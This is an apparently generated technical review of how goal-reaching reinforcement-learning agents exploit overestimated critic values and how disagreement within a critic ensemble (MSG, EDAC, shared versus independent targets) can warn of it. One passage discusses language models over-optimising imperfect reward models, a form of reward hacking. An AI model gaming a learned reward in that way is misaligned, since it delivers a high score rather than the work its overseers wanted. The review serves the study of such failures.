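# Critic ensemble disagreement as a warning of exploited value errors in goal-reaching agents

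## How can a goal-reaching agent exploit errors in its own value estimates?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach many different goals, such as a robot arm that can bring a box to any spot on a table or a simulated ant that can walk to any point in a maze. Many such agents rely on a critic, a learned function that estimates how good a state or an action is for reaching a given goal, and choose whatever the critic rates highest. This works when the ratings are accurate, but the highest-rated option is more likely than the others to be overrated, so an agent that keeps choosing it will repeatedly act on such errors. One remedy is to train several critics and treat disagreement among them as a warning. To judge this remedy, we need to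 know what kinds of error a critic makes and how the agent comes to act on them.

### The goal-reaching problem

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of simulated mazes, robot-arm tasks and drawing tasks. In its setup, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ at each time step, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A goal $g$ is another state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ gives the probability of each action, and a good policy gets from any state to any other in as few steps as possible.

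The goal-conditioned value $V(s,g)$ is the return the agent can expect when it starts in state $s$ and pursues goal $g$, and $Q(s,a,g)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed to $a$. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. A common reward is −1 for every step before the goal and 0 on arrival, so faster routes have higher returns. A critic is a neural network that approximates $V$ or $Q$, and its estimates are written $\hat{V}$ and $\hat{Q}$.

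Many critics learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves $\hat{Q}(s,a,g)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a',g).$$

The reward $r$ in this formula is observed, and the rest is the critic's own estimate one step later, at $s'$. The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, uses the return that the agent collected by the end of the episode. TD learning can join pieces of experience from different episodes, which is a large advantage when no single episode runs from $s$ to $g$. However, an error in the estimate at $s'$ passes into the estimate at $s$, and from there to the states before it.

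An untrained agent rarely reaches its goal, so at first nearly every reward is −1 and there is little to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by storing each episode again with the original goal replaced by a state the agent did reach. For example, a hockey shot that misses the net on the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right. This relabelling is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. When the task was to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, a deep Q-learning agent could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

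Relabelling also lets an agent learn offline, from a fixed dataset of trajectories that have no goal labels. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recipe in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, where the training goal for a state is sometimes that state itself, sometimes a later state of the same trajectory, and sometimes a random state from the dataset. Random goals help the critic connect trajectories, but they also produce state-goal pairs that no recorded trajectory links. Some of these goals are unreachable from the state they are paired with, as *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out. For an unlinked pair, the training target is −1 plus another of the critic's own estimates. An agent that can still act in its environment will eventually test a wrong estimate and record the disappointing result.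 An offline agent cannot, which is why its policy can keep exploiting extrapolation errors in regions the data covers poorly, according to *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### From value to predicted distance

With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, value and distance are the same number with opposite signs. If the shortest route from $s$ to $g$ takes $d$ steps, then $V(s,g) = -d$, the identity on which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, built a route planner. Discounting bends the relation. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the conversion, which follows from summing a geometric series:

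$$V(s,g) = -(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{d-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}, \qquad d = \frac{\log\big(1+(1-\gamma)V(s,g)\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

If the agent instead earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then $V(s,g)=\gamma^d$ and $d = \log V(s,g)/\log\gamma$. Either way, a higher value means a shorter distance.

The curve has a practical consequence. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and suppose that the critic's value is too high by exactly 1.

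| True distance (steps) | True value | Predicted distance if the value is 1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −18.2 | 18.8 |
| 100 | −63.4 | 97.3 |
| 500 | −99.3 | 408 |

The same error in value corresponds to about one step of distance at short range and 92 steps at long range. A goal the agent can never reach has a value of −100, within 1 of the value of a goal 500 steps away. Small errors in value can therefore make a very distant or unreachable goal look merely far.

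The formula also assumes that the agent always takes the same number of steps to reach the goal. In a random environment, the value depends on the average of $\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the arrival time (*NFTR*, 2026). Suppose the agent arrives after 10 steps half the time and after 190 steps otherwise. The mean is 100 steps, but a perfectly accurate critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a converted distance of 64, because discounting gives quick arrivals more weight. Comparisons of predicted and actual step counts have to allow for this difference.

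### Familiar parts, unfamiliar pairs

An input is out-of-distribution when the training data cover it poorly. For a goal-conditioned critic, this can happen in four ways. The state may be new, such as an arm posture absent from the data. The action may be new in a familiar state. The goal may be a configuration that no trajectory reached. Or the state and goal may each be common in the data, but no trajectory leads from that state to that goal.

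These cases arise at different times. During offline TD training, the target uses the value of actions that the current policy would take, and the dataset may contain none like them. The states in the target all come from the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore concludes that unfamiliar actions affect training but unfamiliar states do not, because the policy encounters those states only when it runs. That conclusion applies to critics without a goal input. A goal-conditioned critic can be given an unfamiliar state-goal pair during training, when relabelling draws a random goal, and at test time, when a user or planner chooses the goal.

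More data from the same policies may not cover every pair of start and goal. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five states. The data contain moves from state 2 to state 3 and from state 3 to state 4, but none of the policies that collected the data ever goes from 2 to 4, so no number of trajectories from them will include one that does. TD learning can still find the route by passing value back from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. A method that only imitates what led to each recorded outcome is not guaranteed to find it.

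*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid on which an agent carries boxes to target squares. In training, the agent moves the boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With enough training, it has seen every start and every goal, but never a start paired with a goal in the opposite quarter. These unfamiliar pairs can also lead the agent into unfamiliar states. If it carries one box all the way while the others are still halfway, it creates an arrangement that never occurred in training.

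When a critic has no evidence about a pair, it extrapolates, and the direction of its error can be systematic. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that a standard network learned in a maze. The network gave high values to states that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood in between and the walk around it was long. The paper describes this as value leaking through the walls.

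### Why choosing the maximum favours overestimates

Errors would matter less if the agent drew its options at random, since some would flatter the option and others would do the opposite. But it takes the best-looking one. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, state the resulting bias as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\big].$$

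Even if every estimate is correct on average, the largest is too high on average. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) note in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* that statisticians call this max-operator bias and economists call it the winner's curse, since the bidder who wins an auction tends to be the one who overrated the prize.

For example, suppose an agent can choose any of 100 goals, all exactly 20 steps away. The critic's predicted distances have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 steps. The agent picks the goal with the shortest predicted distance. The smallest of 100 independent standard normal numbers is about −2.5 on average, so the critic underestimates the distance to the chosen goal by about $2.5 \times 3 = 7.5$ steps on average, predicting 12.5 steps instead of 20.

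With 10 goals to choose from, the average shortfall is 4.6 steps, and with 1,000 it is 9.7. The shortfall grows slowly with the number of goals but in direct proportion to the size of the errors, so accuracy on the worst inputs matters more than the number of goals. Suppose 90 of the 100 goals are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 1, and the other 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 6. All are still 20 steps away. The goal that looks nearest is now one of the unfamiliar ten about 98 times in 100, and on average it looks more than 9 steps too close. The agent favors unfamiliar goals only because it chooses the shortest estimated distance, and the largest underestimates occur where data are sparse.

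With real critics, the selection effect can be weaker or stronger than in the example. A network tends to make similar errors for neighbouring goals, so 100 goals may amount to far fewer independent draws, which weakens the effect. Real goals also differ in their true distance, and where those differences are large compared with the errors, the goal that looks nearest is usually near. However, systematic errors, such as the leak through maze walls, add to the selection effect.

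A goal-reaching agent can make this kind of choice in three places:

- **Actions.** In each state it takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}(s,a,g)$, or trains a policy network to output such actions. The same maximum sits inside the TD target, where, as Sheikh and Bölöni explain, positive and negative errors no longer cancel and the positive ones pile up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, is blunt about the outcome: if a policy can produce unfamiliar actions whose estimated values are wrongly very large, it will learn to produce them.
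- **Subgoals.** For a distant goal the agent may pick an intermediate state $w$, for instance the one with the smallest sum of predicted distances from $s$ to $w$ and from $w$ to $g$. Both terms can be wrong, and a candidate wins most easily when both are wrong in its favour.
- **Routes.** A planner can treat stored states as the nodes of a graph, use predicted distances as the lengths of its edges and search for the shortest path. Opryshko and colleagues work with 4,000 states, which makes nearly 16 million ordered pairs for the critic to judge. A single pair that wrongly looks close, a false shortcut, can draw many routes through it.

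### What counts as value exploitation

Value exploitation occurs when the agent chooses an action, subgoal or route because the critic overestimates it, so that the result falls short of the prediction. The gap to measure is

$$\hat{V}(s,g) - V^{\pi}(s,g),$$

the predicted return minus the return that the agent's actual policy $\pi$ achieves on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation in the same spirit, by comparing an estimate with the true value of the policy that acts greedily on it.

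Ordinary prediction error is the gap on options that were not selected for their high ratings. In the example with 100 equally uncertain goals, a goal drawn at random has an average gap of zero and the chosen goal a gap of 7.5 steps, though the same critic rated both. This suggests testing for exploited errors by sending the agent to random goals as well as goals it chose, then comparing the shortfalls. A shortfall may also arise because the critic predicts distances for a competent policy while the real policy gets stuck. In the failed navigation runs that Opryshko and colleagues examined, the dominant cause was the policy getting stuck or overshooting near a subgoal, not infeasible plans. Such failures lengthen trips to random goals too, so the comparison helps separate them from exploited errors.

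An agent exploits an overestimate only if the overestimate changes its choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) notes that over-optimistic values are not necessarily a problem. If every predicted distance is 5 steps too short, the ranking of goals stays the same and the agent makes the same choice. Route planning is an exception because the errors add up along a path. A path of ten edges looks 50 steps too short and a path of two edges only 10, so the planner favours routes with many edges.

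A wrongly specified goal is a different fault from an error in the value estimates. In the box-pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the goal specifies only the box's position, within a tolerance. If the person who set the task also wanted the box upright, the agent may deliver it on its side in exactly the predicted number of steps. The predicted and achieved returns would then agree, so studying the critic's errors would not reveal the fault.

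Value exploitation resembles the over-optimisation of learned rewards. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that scores answers the way human raters would, and then optimise the language model for a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers performance as measured by a better one. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the top score, much as the agent above keeps the nearest-looking of 100 goals. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between learned and true reward grows with the strength of the optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that a learned score can have large errors close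 to its training data, so unfamiliar inputs are only one of several sources of exploitable error. This also applies to critics. The main difference is that a reward model stands in for human judgement, which is expensive to obtain, whereas a critic predicts something the agent can check, if it is allowed to act, by walking to the goal and counting the steps.

### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and uncertainty that it cannot

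Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as relevant data arrive. A critic has this kind of uncertainty about an action it was never trained on in a given state. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the larger epistemic uncertainty of unfamiliar actions to larger estimation errors, which then accumulate through TD updates. Irreducible uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. For example, one of the OGBench mazes contains two "black holes" that send the agent to one of three exits at random, so the agent can't learn to predict the next exit however much data it has.

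A good critic predicts the average outcome. If the three exits lie 10, 50 and 90 steps from the goal, it predicts 50, and a single 90-step trip is bad luck rather than evidence of exploitation. Many offline methods instead use an expectile loss, which penalises value estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. This lets them estimate the value of the best recorded action without evaluating unrecorded ones, but the loss does not distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome. If errors on the low side get nine times the weight, the critic in this example predicts about 21 steps (ignoring discounting), and the agent heads for the black hole because the critic underestimates the average trip.

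Bae and colleagues call the resulting failure a path mirage, in which a few lucky trajectories make an unreliable route look dependable. Park and colleagues also list optimistic bias in random environments among the field's open problems. Critic ensembles are meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, on the assumption that separately trained critics will differ most where the data are least informative. The 21-step estimate has a different cause. The dataset may contain thousands of trips through the black hole, and training on them with the same loss pushes every critic toward 21.

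## How is disagreement among critics measured, and what creates it?

An ensemble of critics returns several estimates for the same input, but the agent needs one number to act on. It also needs a measure of their spread if disagreement is to serve as a warning. Both are easy to compute, but the spread is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how the critics learn. One popular training method erases much of the information that would make the spread useful as a warning.

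### Mean, spread and pessimistic estimates

Let $x$ stand for the input, either a state and a goal or a state, an action and a goal, and let $\hat{Q}_1(x),\dots,\hat{Q}_N(x)$ be the estimates of $N$ critics. The ensemble mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Q}_i(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{Q}_i(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2}.$$

The two usual pessimistic estimates are the ensemble minimum and the lower confidence bound (LCB), which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

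$$\hat{Q}_{\min}(x) = \min_i \hat{Q}_i(x), \qquad \hat{Q}_{\mathrm{LCB}}(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

The designer chooses $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose five critics each predict the distance for two state-goal pairs. A low value means a long distance, so a pessimistic distance estimate adds the standard deviation or takes the longest prediction.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
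|---|---|---|
| Predicted steps | 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 4, 16, 5, 18, 7 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 5.8 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Longest prediction | 11 | 18 |

An agent with only the first critic would choose pair B, which that critic estimates at 4 steps. An agent that used the mean would have no preference, and one that used either pessimistic estimate would choose pair A. The true distance for pair B could still be 4 steps. A large spread is a reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

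Werge and colleagues use another measure of spread, the average absolute difference between every two critics' estimates, which is 0.8 for pair A and 7.8 for pair B. One stray critic affects this measure less than it affects the standard deviation, because the deviations are not squared. Ten critics require 45 differences, which take very little compute compared with running the networks.

Whether disagreement is measured in steps or in value matters more. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a standard deviation of 5 steps corresponds to about 4.1 in value around a distance of 20, but only about 0.03 around a distance of 500. An alarm with a fixed threshold in value will therefore rarely trigger for distant goals, where predicted distances are least reliable.

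The minimum has a further property that is easy to overlook, which is that it depends on the size of the ensemble. An extra critic can lower the minimum or leave it alone, but it can't raise it. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, give an approximation for critics whose estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$:

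$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}_{\min}(x)\big] \approx m(x) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)s(x).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the spreads of pairs A and B stayed at 0.6 and 5.8 while the ensemble grew, the formula would give these results:

| Critics | Standard deviations below the mean | Expected longest distance, pair A | Expected longest distance, pair B |
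|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 10.8 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| 64 | 2.35 | 11.5 | 23.7 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 11.9 | 27.7 |

This is the winner's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic of many critics tends to be one that overestimates the distance. Adding critics therefore also adds caution, mostly on inputs where the critics disagree. With the LCB, a designer can set the caution through $\beta$ and choose the number of critics separately.

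### What random starting weights leave behind

The critics in a standard ensemble have the same architecture, data and training loss but different random initial weights, so any disagreement that remains after training must come mainly from the initialization.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* with a short chain of states and a critic that is a table of numbers. In the data, the agent always takes action $a$. The policy under evaluation does the same, except in state 3, where it takes action $b$. The data contains no examples of $b$ in state 3, so training never changes that entry of the table.

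Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, $\gamma = 0.7$, and two critics start with −2 and −6 for the untouched entry. TD learning sets the value of state 2 to $-1 + 0.7 \times (-2) = -2.4$ in the first table and to $-1 + 0.7 \times (-6) = -5.2$ in the second. For state 1 the values are −2.7 and −4.6. Both tables fit the recorded steps perfectly, so further training on the same data would change neither. If the policy took $a$ in state 3 as well, the data would cover its whole route and both tables would end up with the same values, whatever their starting numbers.

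The two critics disagree about state 1, even though the data contain that state and the action taken there, because the gap in the data lies two steps later. Zanger and colleagues call this value uncertainty, in contrast to myopic uncertainty, which concerns only the next reward or the next state. When they trained 128 neural networks on such a chain, the variance across networks was high in the early states for policies likely to take $b$ at some point, and low near the end of the chain. A goal-reaching agent needs critics that disagree in this way to detect unfamiliar pairs of familiar states and goals.

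In a neural network no entry is entirely untouched, since training at one input changes the output at others. For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues derive what is left of the starting weights. Let $X$ be the recorded inputs, $X'$ the inputs one step later, $r$ the rewards and $f_0$ the network's output before training. After training, the output is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - K(x)\,\big[f_0(X) - \gamma f_0(X') - r\big].$$

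The bracket holds the initial TD errors on the data. $K(x)$ is a row of weights that depends on how similar $x$ is to the recorded inputs, as the network represents them. At a recorded input, the correction removes the TD error completely. At an input unlike anything in the data, the weights are close to zero, so the output stays close to its random starting value $f_0(x)$. All critics have the same $K(x)$, so their final outputs differ only through $f_0$. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) uses the same dependence to compute the variance of an infinite ensemble with a single model.

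The formula also shows a weakness in using disagreement as a warning. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on the network's own measure of similarity. If that measure rates points on opposite sides of a maze wall as similar, every critic will extend values from one side to the other in the same way, and they will agree on a wrong value.

An and colleagues measured disagreement among ten critics on data from a simulated running robot. They compared actions from the policy that had collected the data with uniformly random actions in the same states. The standard deviation of the critics' value estimates was higher for the random actions.

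### The spread of returns is a different quantity

A distributional critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of the average, so a single network already outputs a spread. Teng, van de Panne and Wood (2022), in *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this spread from the spread across an ensemble. The ensemble's spread reflects uncertainty about the network's parameters, whereas the distributional critic's spread reflects how much the return itself varies.

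The spread of a single critic's predicted distribution can differ greatly from the disagreement among critics. In the earlier black-hole example, with exits 10, 50 and 90 steps from the goal, a perfect distributional critic predicts a standard deviation of about 33 steps. Five perfect critics all make the same prediction, so their disagreement is zero. On a fixed route that no trajectory covers, each critic may predict a narrow distribution because the environment contains no randomness, but one may centre it on 5 steps and another on 50.

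In practice the two overlap. Teng and colleagues point out that a distributional critic also learns from its own estimates, which are unreliable for unfamiliar actions early in training. These errors widen its predicted distribution, so part of the spread comes from missing data. A wide distribution from one critic is therefore weak evidence of either one unless it can be compared with the distributions from other critics.

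### Independent and shared targets

In the chain example, each critic computed its training target from its own estimate of the next step. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, call these independent targets. They contrast them with a more common design, in which all critics learn from one shared pessimistic target. If the policy takes action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, the two are

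$$\text{independent: } y_i = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_i(s',a'), \qquad \text{shared: } y = r + \gamma\,\big[\mu(s',a') - \sigma(s',a')\big].$$

Some algorithms use the ensemble minimum instead of $\mu - \sigma$. In both designs, the agent also uses a pessimistic estimate to choose actions.

In the chain, the two starting values of −2 and −6 have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the shared target for state 2 is $-1 + 0.7 \times (-6) = -5.2$. Both critics learn −5.2 and no longer disagree about state 2. The learned value is still cautious, but the spread no longer shows that the route ahead runs into a gap. Ghasemipour and colleagues show more generally that, for infinitely wide networks with shared targets, the variance at the next-step inputs is the same after every round of training, so it cannot build up along a route.

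Their main result is that shared targets can even make the estimate optimistic. The theorem needs three ingredients:

- The matrix $C$ gives the weights with which fitted values at the recorded inputs determine the predictions at the next-step inputs.
- The vector $e_i$ is the part of critic $i$'s random starting output that survives one round of fitting at the next-step inputs.
- The matrix $G = I + \gamma C + \dots + \gamma^t C^t$ describes how repeated rounds pass values back along the recorded trajectories.

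If $\gamma\lVert C\rVert < 1$, so that training does not diverge, both designs end with the same expected value minus a penalty. The penalties are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(G e_i)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } G\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. Independent targets pass each critic's leftover along the trajectories and only then measure the spread. The result is the root of an average of squares, which is never negative. With shared targets the order is reversed, and the penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations in which some weights may be negative.

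A negative weight arises when lowering the value at one input raises the network's prediction at another. Suppose two leftovers are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the relevant row of $G$ is $(1, -0.5)$. The shared penalty is $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$. Subtracting it raises the estimate 0.5 above the expected value, although every step was meant to be cautious. The independent penalty is $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 \times 9} \approx 1.8$.

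To see whether this happens outside a contrived example, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated random data with linear critics. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps, with states and actions of 30 dimensions each and $\gamma = 0.5$. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded runs with $\gamma\lVert C\rVert \ge 1$. In 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22%, the shared penalty had the wrong sign for at least one of the 25 next-step inputs. This shows that the flaw is easy to produce, but it can't be used to estimate how often the flaw occurs in practice, because a single bad input was enough for a run to count and the datasets had none of the structure of a real task.

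Shared targets can also give reasonable lower bounds, as they did in another test by Ghasemipour and colleagues. The researchers removed the middle of a one-dimensional track from the data and evaluated a policy that always moves right. With independent targets, 64 critics disagreed about states to the left of the gap, where the policy still has to cross it, and agreed about states to the right.

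The theorem shows one way shared targets can fail, but it does not predict how much critics will disagree in practice. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks towards the infinite case the theorem describes, the variance nearly vanished and the useful pattern disappeared. The pattern remained under a different scaling of the weights, which lets very wide networks learn features from the data.

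### MSG and the ant mazes

Ghasemipour and colleagues developed an offline algorithm called Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). It trains $N$ critics, each on its own targets, and adjusts the policy to maximise $\mu - \beta\sigma$, with $\beta$ set to 4 or 8 in the maze tests. By the formula for the expected minimum, an ensemble would need roughly 19,000 critics for its minimum to be as cautious as $\beta = 4$.

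The hardest tests were the antmaze tasks from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. A simulated four-legged ant has to cross a maze from one corner to the opposite one. The data consist of trips along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join pieces of different trips, and it earns a reward only near the end. The table compares MSG with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a strong earlier method that avoids evaluating actions that aren't in the data. Each maze has two datasets, "play" and "diverse".

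| Task | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Four critics were enough to beat IQL, and the larger ensemble helped most in the large mazes. The MSG scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best of eight settings for each task. Those settings were chosen by running the agent in the maze, which a purely offline user could not do. The ant also has the same destination every time, so the scores do not show how MSG would handle goals missing from the data.

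The ant failed these mazes completely when the critics shared targets, whether the target was the LCB or the minimum and whether there were 4 or 64 critics. These programs differed from MSG by two lines of code. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran only two random seeds for each of these settings, compared with five for MSG, but chance is unlikely to explain a total failure on every maze.

The results are less clear for D4RL's locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots run or hop. Four critics with a shared LCB target did worse than a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues report conflicting results for the shared minimum, which is level with MSG in the main text but far below it in the appendix. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's scores dropped on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same.

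Disagreement alone was not always enough for MSG. Ghasemipour and colleagues added a second penalty to the critic's training loss, which lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions, however much the critics disagree. They found that this can be necessary when the data are narrow, for example when they contain only expert behaviour. Critics estimate the value of an untried action by generalising from actions in the data. If all of those were good, the data don't show how bad a poor action would be, and the critics' disagreement is not a reliable guide to their error. The penalty also helped with hopping and walking robots, whose dynamics can be chaotic, so that small departures from the data hurt performance. On the large maze with the "play" data, the best setting for 4 critics used the penalty, but the best setting for 64 critics did not.

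### How many critics, and at what cost?

In the runtime comparison by Ghasemipour and colleagues, training with 64 separate critics ran at 11% of the speed of training with one, and training with four ran at 64%. They therefore tried three designs that need less computation, taken from image classification and similar fields. A multi-head ensemble shares one network body but has a separate output for each member. A multi-input multi-output network takes several copies of the input and returns several predictions. A batch ensemble uses shared weight matrices, which each member rescales differently. With 64 members, the multi-head version kept 88% of the single critic's speed. But all three designs were unreliable in the mazes and failed under most settings, although batch ensembles did well on the locomotion tasks.

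The method of Zanger and colleagues shows that shared layers are not necessarily the problem. It uses an artificial task whose correct value function is a fixed random network, and measures how well a second network recovers that function from the same data. This replaces training many critics on the real task. The error stays large where the data leave the values undetermined. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the average error of $M$ such outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of $M+1$ independent critics.

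One test used a grid world in which the agent has to open a door of a given colour. The policy that collected the data was competent except in certain layouts, so some doors were poor choices. Before each task, the agent could reject the colours with the highest uncertainty. On the largest grids, random rejection gave an average return of 3.4. Ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 critics gave 4.6, 6.1 and 6.5, and the single model gave 6.7. This test is simpler than the ant mazes because the uncertainty was used only to rank a few tasks, not to shape the policy during training.

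The same theory explains why small ensembles give unreliable warnings. The sample variance of $N$ independent critics follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom, so its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. That is 141% with 2 critics, 71% with 5, 38% with 15 and 18% with 64. Two critics may agree closely on an input where a hundred would be widely scattered. A pair can still reduce overestimation on average over millions of training steps, but its disagreement is unreliable for judging a single goal.

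### Forcing critics to differ

Another way to use fewer critics is to make each one add more to the spread. An and colleagues began with SAC-N, which extends the standard soft actor-critic algorithm from two critics to $N$ and uses their lowest value estimate as a shared target. It scored well on the locomotion tasks but sometimes needed a very large ensemble, such as 500 critics for one hopping dataset.

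They traced this to the slopes of the critics. Suppose that two critics agree on a value of −10 for a recorded action, and that a small change to the action raises one estimate by 2 and the other by 2.2. The new estimates are −8 and −7.8, so the critics still nearly agree. If the true value has fallen to −12, both are far too high and neither the spread nor the minimum reveals it. Had the second critic's estimate fallen by 2 instead, the estimates would be −8 and −12, with a wide spread and a safe minimum. In general, if the critics agree at the recorded action $a$, then a distance $k$ away in direction $w$

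$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat{Q}_i(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\mathsf T}\operatorname{Var}\big(\nabla_a \hat{Q}_i(s,a)\big)\,w.$$

When the critics' gradients all point the same way, the variance stays low in at least one direction, and the policy can move away from the data in that direction with little penalty.

Their remedy, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), adds a term to the training loss that penalises critics for having similar gradients at recorded actions, measured by the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients. On the hopping tasks, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics and EDAC fewer than 50. Average scores over all 18 locomotion datasets were nearly the same, at 84.5 for SAC-N and 85.2 for EDAC. With its largest ensemble, SAC-N took 44 seconds per 1,000 training steps and used 5.1 GB of memory, compared with 31 seconds and 1.8 GB for EDAC. EDAC improved most on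 SAC-N's score on a pen-turning task with 25 human demonstrations, totalling only 5,000 steps, where EDAC scored 52 and SAC-N 10.

EDAC also trains its critics on a shared target, which seems to conflict with the maze results, but An and colleagues tested it on locomotion and robot-hand tasks, and the theorem about optimistic estimates covers the LCB rather than the minimum. SAC-N's success may be fragile. An and colleagues report a score of 100 on one of the hopping datasets, while a table of published results in *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists 41. For EDAC on the same data, the two sources agree to within 0.1.

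Forced diversity makes disagreement harder to interpret as a warning, because part of the spread comes from the added term and depends on that term's weight as well as on the data. EDAC also separates the critics only with respect to the action, so two critics with very different action gradients could still extrapolate in the same way to an unfamiliar goal. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) instead separates critics by environment, training them so that their variance is low in the normal environment and high in a set of altered ones. This requires the designer to choose in advance what should count as unfamiliar.

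### Ensemble design in 2025 and 2026

Ensembles and the shared target have both become routine. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two critics as standard in offline actor-critic methods. In its experiments, removing the second critic from two established methods made both perform worse on an ant maze and a robot-arm task, though the paper's new method works with one critic. In goal-reaching, *VaDar* (2026) uses ten critics by default and takes their mean or minimum separately for each subgoal.

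*UACER* (2025) gives all its critics the same target and relies on random initial weights, added noise and different architectures to keep them diverse. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) describes its critics as independently trained, but they all learn from the target $r + \gamma(\hat{Q}_{\min} - \alpha\sigma)$, which combines both forms of shared pessimism. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this target raised average returns on six online locomotion tasks by about 18% over two standard algorithms. This result does not resolve the objection from the offline mazes, because the returns are averages of each run's best score and an online agent can correct an optimistic estimate by acting on it.

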